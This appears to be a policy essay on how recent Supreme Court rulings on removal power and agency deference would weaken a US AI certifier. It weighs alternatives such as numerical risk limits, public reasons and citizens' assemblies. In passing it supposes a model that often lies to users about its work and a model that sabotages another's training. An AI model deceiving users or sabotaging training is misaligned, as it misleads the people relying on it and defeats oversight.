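It is now much harder for Congress to insulate an American certifier from the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, saying their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that most independent agencies relied on.

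Chief Justice John Roberts justified the ruling on democratic grounds, writing that officials the president can dismiss are "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had long been able to limit the grounds for removal. She called the result "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

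Roberts's reason is weaker for AI safety than it sounds, because voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once and a second-term president can't run again. But the dissent doesn't solve the problem of an official whom nobody can dismiss for poor judgement.

An authority that can refuse a release or order a shutdown almost certainly exercises executive power. The president could therefore fire its leaders for refusing to approve a model, whatever terms of office Congress gave them. The president could probably also fire the seven members of the Independent Commission for Democratic AI in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, despite having to choose them from names supplied by Congress. That commission would also run a fund holding half the equity of the largest AI companies. The public would share in the companies' profits, but the commission would lose money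 on its own holdings whenever it pressed a company to hold a model back.

The rule has few exceptions. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), all that survives of the 1935 decision is that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" may fall outside it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without such power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a separate, narrow ruling in which the Court found that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case before Trump fired her. In 2025 the Court had tied the Federal Reserve's special position to the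 tradition of the First and Second Banks, a history that a new AI authority couldn't claim even with a charter system borrowed from banking.

Congress could still create a testing body of its own, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. It could examine model A and publish its findings. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so this body couldn't open or close the gate.

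Congress could also give the final decision to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does. The president can't fire a federal judge, but under that draft the judge acts only if the Commerce Department asks. The president can't fire state regulators either, and Jayapal would let states adopt stricter rules and let their attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

Congress should also plan for a vacancy in the certifier's post. If the law lets models proceed unless the certifier objects, a president who wants fewer obstacles could fire the certifier and appoint nobody. Under a law that requires approval first, as drug law does, the president would have to find a replacement willing to approve the models.

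### What judges would defer to

The Court has also reduced agencies' power to regulate under unclear laws, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands presidents power to fire officials* notes. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, unless Congress has left the choice to the agency.

Suppose a law requires models to be "adequately aligned", and the certifier rejects A because it often lies to users about its work. A judge would decide independently whether "aligned" covers honesty. But the certifier's finding that A lies too often depends on evidence and on a choice the law left to the certifier, and judges still tend to respect technical findings of this kind. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Court said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

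Judges would be less willing to let a certifier claim a large new power under an old law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. Stopping a frontier training run would probably qualify. A charter law should therefore explicitly authorise the certifier to stop training and internal use as well as release.

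These rulings weaken the certifier in two ways. The president can dismiss officials who refuse to certify a model, and a developer can ask a judge to reject the officials' reading of the law. Precise statutes would help with both problems, because a president can't repeal a numerical limit by replacing the person who applies it, and a judge has less room to reinterpret it.

### Setting the limit in public

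Some legislatures already set numerical limits on risk. Dutch flood law aims to ensure that, by 2050, anyone living behind the country's main defences has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. Engineers use long records of water levels to work out how strong each dike must be. Alignment has no comparable records, so a similar limit would at first be mainly a public statement of how cautious the certifier should be. The public could still use it to see when a certifier had quietly accepted ten times the risk.

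Central banking keeps experts answerable without letting politicians make each decision. The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter. Congress could similarly set the limit for AI, let the certifier decide on individual models, and require a public explanation whenever an approved model caused a serious incident. This arrangement would be weaker for AI because inflation figures are published every month, while an alignment failure may stay hidden for years.

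Published reasons would also help if a president intervened. American courts can overturn a decision that an agency hasn't adequately explained. If staff had already published a finding that A was unsafe, a newly appointed certifier who approved A would have to address that finding.

A citizens' assembly could help Congress choose the limit. Organisers pick members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and advocates, deliberate over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution in the referendum that followed. An assembly could weigh a cure for a disease against a small chance of disaster, but it couldn't find flaws in a safety case. Its vote alone also couldn't settle a close question, because with 100 members chosen at random, a 52–48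 result has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Politicians may ignore an assembly they dislike. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. Requiring Congress to vote on the recommended limit would make it harder to ignore quietly.

### What voters said in 2026

The November midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes some version of a charter more likely to get a hearing. But Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

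*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. It doesn't give the sample size or the full question. The result combines AI with data centers, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills and a voter afraid of misaligned models would both count towards the 56%. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so local complaints probably explain part of the figure. The poll result also doesn't show which policies voters wanted.

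Other surveys show the direction of opinion more clearly. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office cites polls in which 57% of voters said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 71% of Americans said that AI is advancing too quickly. Markey concludes that Congress must regulate AI now. The figures suggest that many people would accept some delay, but not how long a delay, since someone who wants a two-month wait and someone who wants a ten-year ban can both say that AI is moving too fast.

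None of these questions covers who should judge a model, and politicians who favour stricter rules disagree on that. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Maria Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards and independent auditors check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Ted Lieu would let the Homeland Security secretary shut systems down after certain catastrophic incidents. A vote for a Democrat in November did not show whether the voter preferred one of these plans or Jayapal's.

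A better survey would describe the main candidates (the developer, a paid auditor, a federal agency and Congress), explain how each could fail, and ask people to choose. It could also ask what chance of catastrophe they would accept for a stated benefit, although the answers might depend on whether the risk is worded as "99.9% safe" or "a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster". Even then, a majority could consent only for itself, and an American poll would leave out people in other countries who would face the same risk. Nor can any poll show whether one model would sabotage the training of another.
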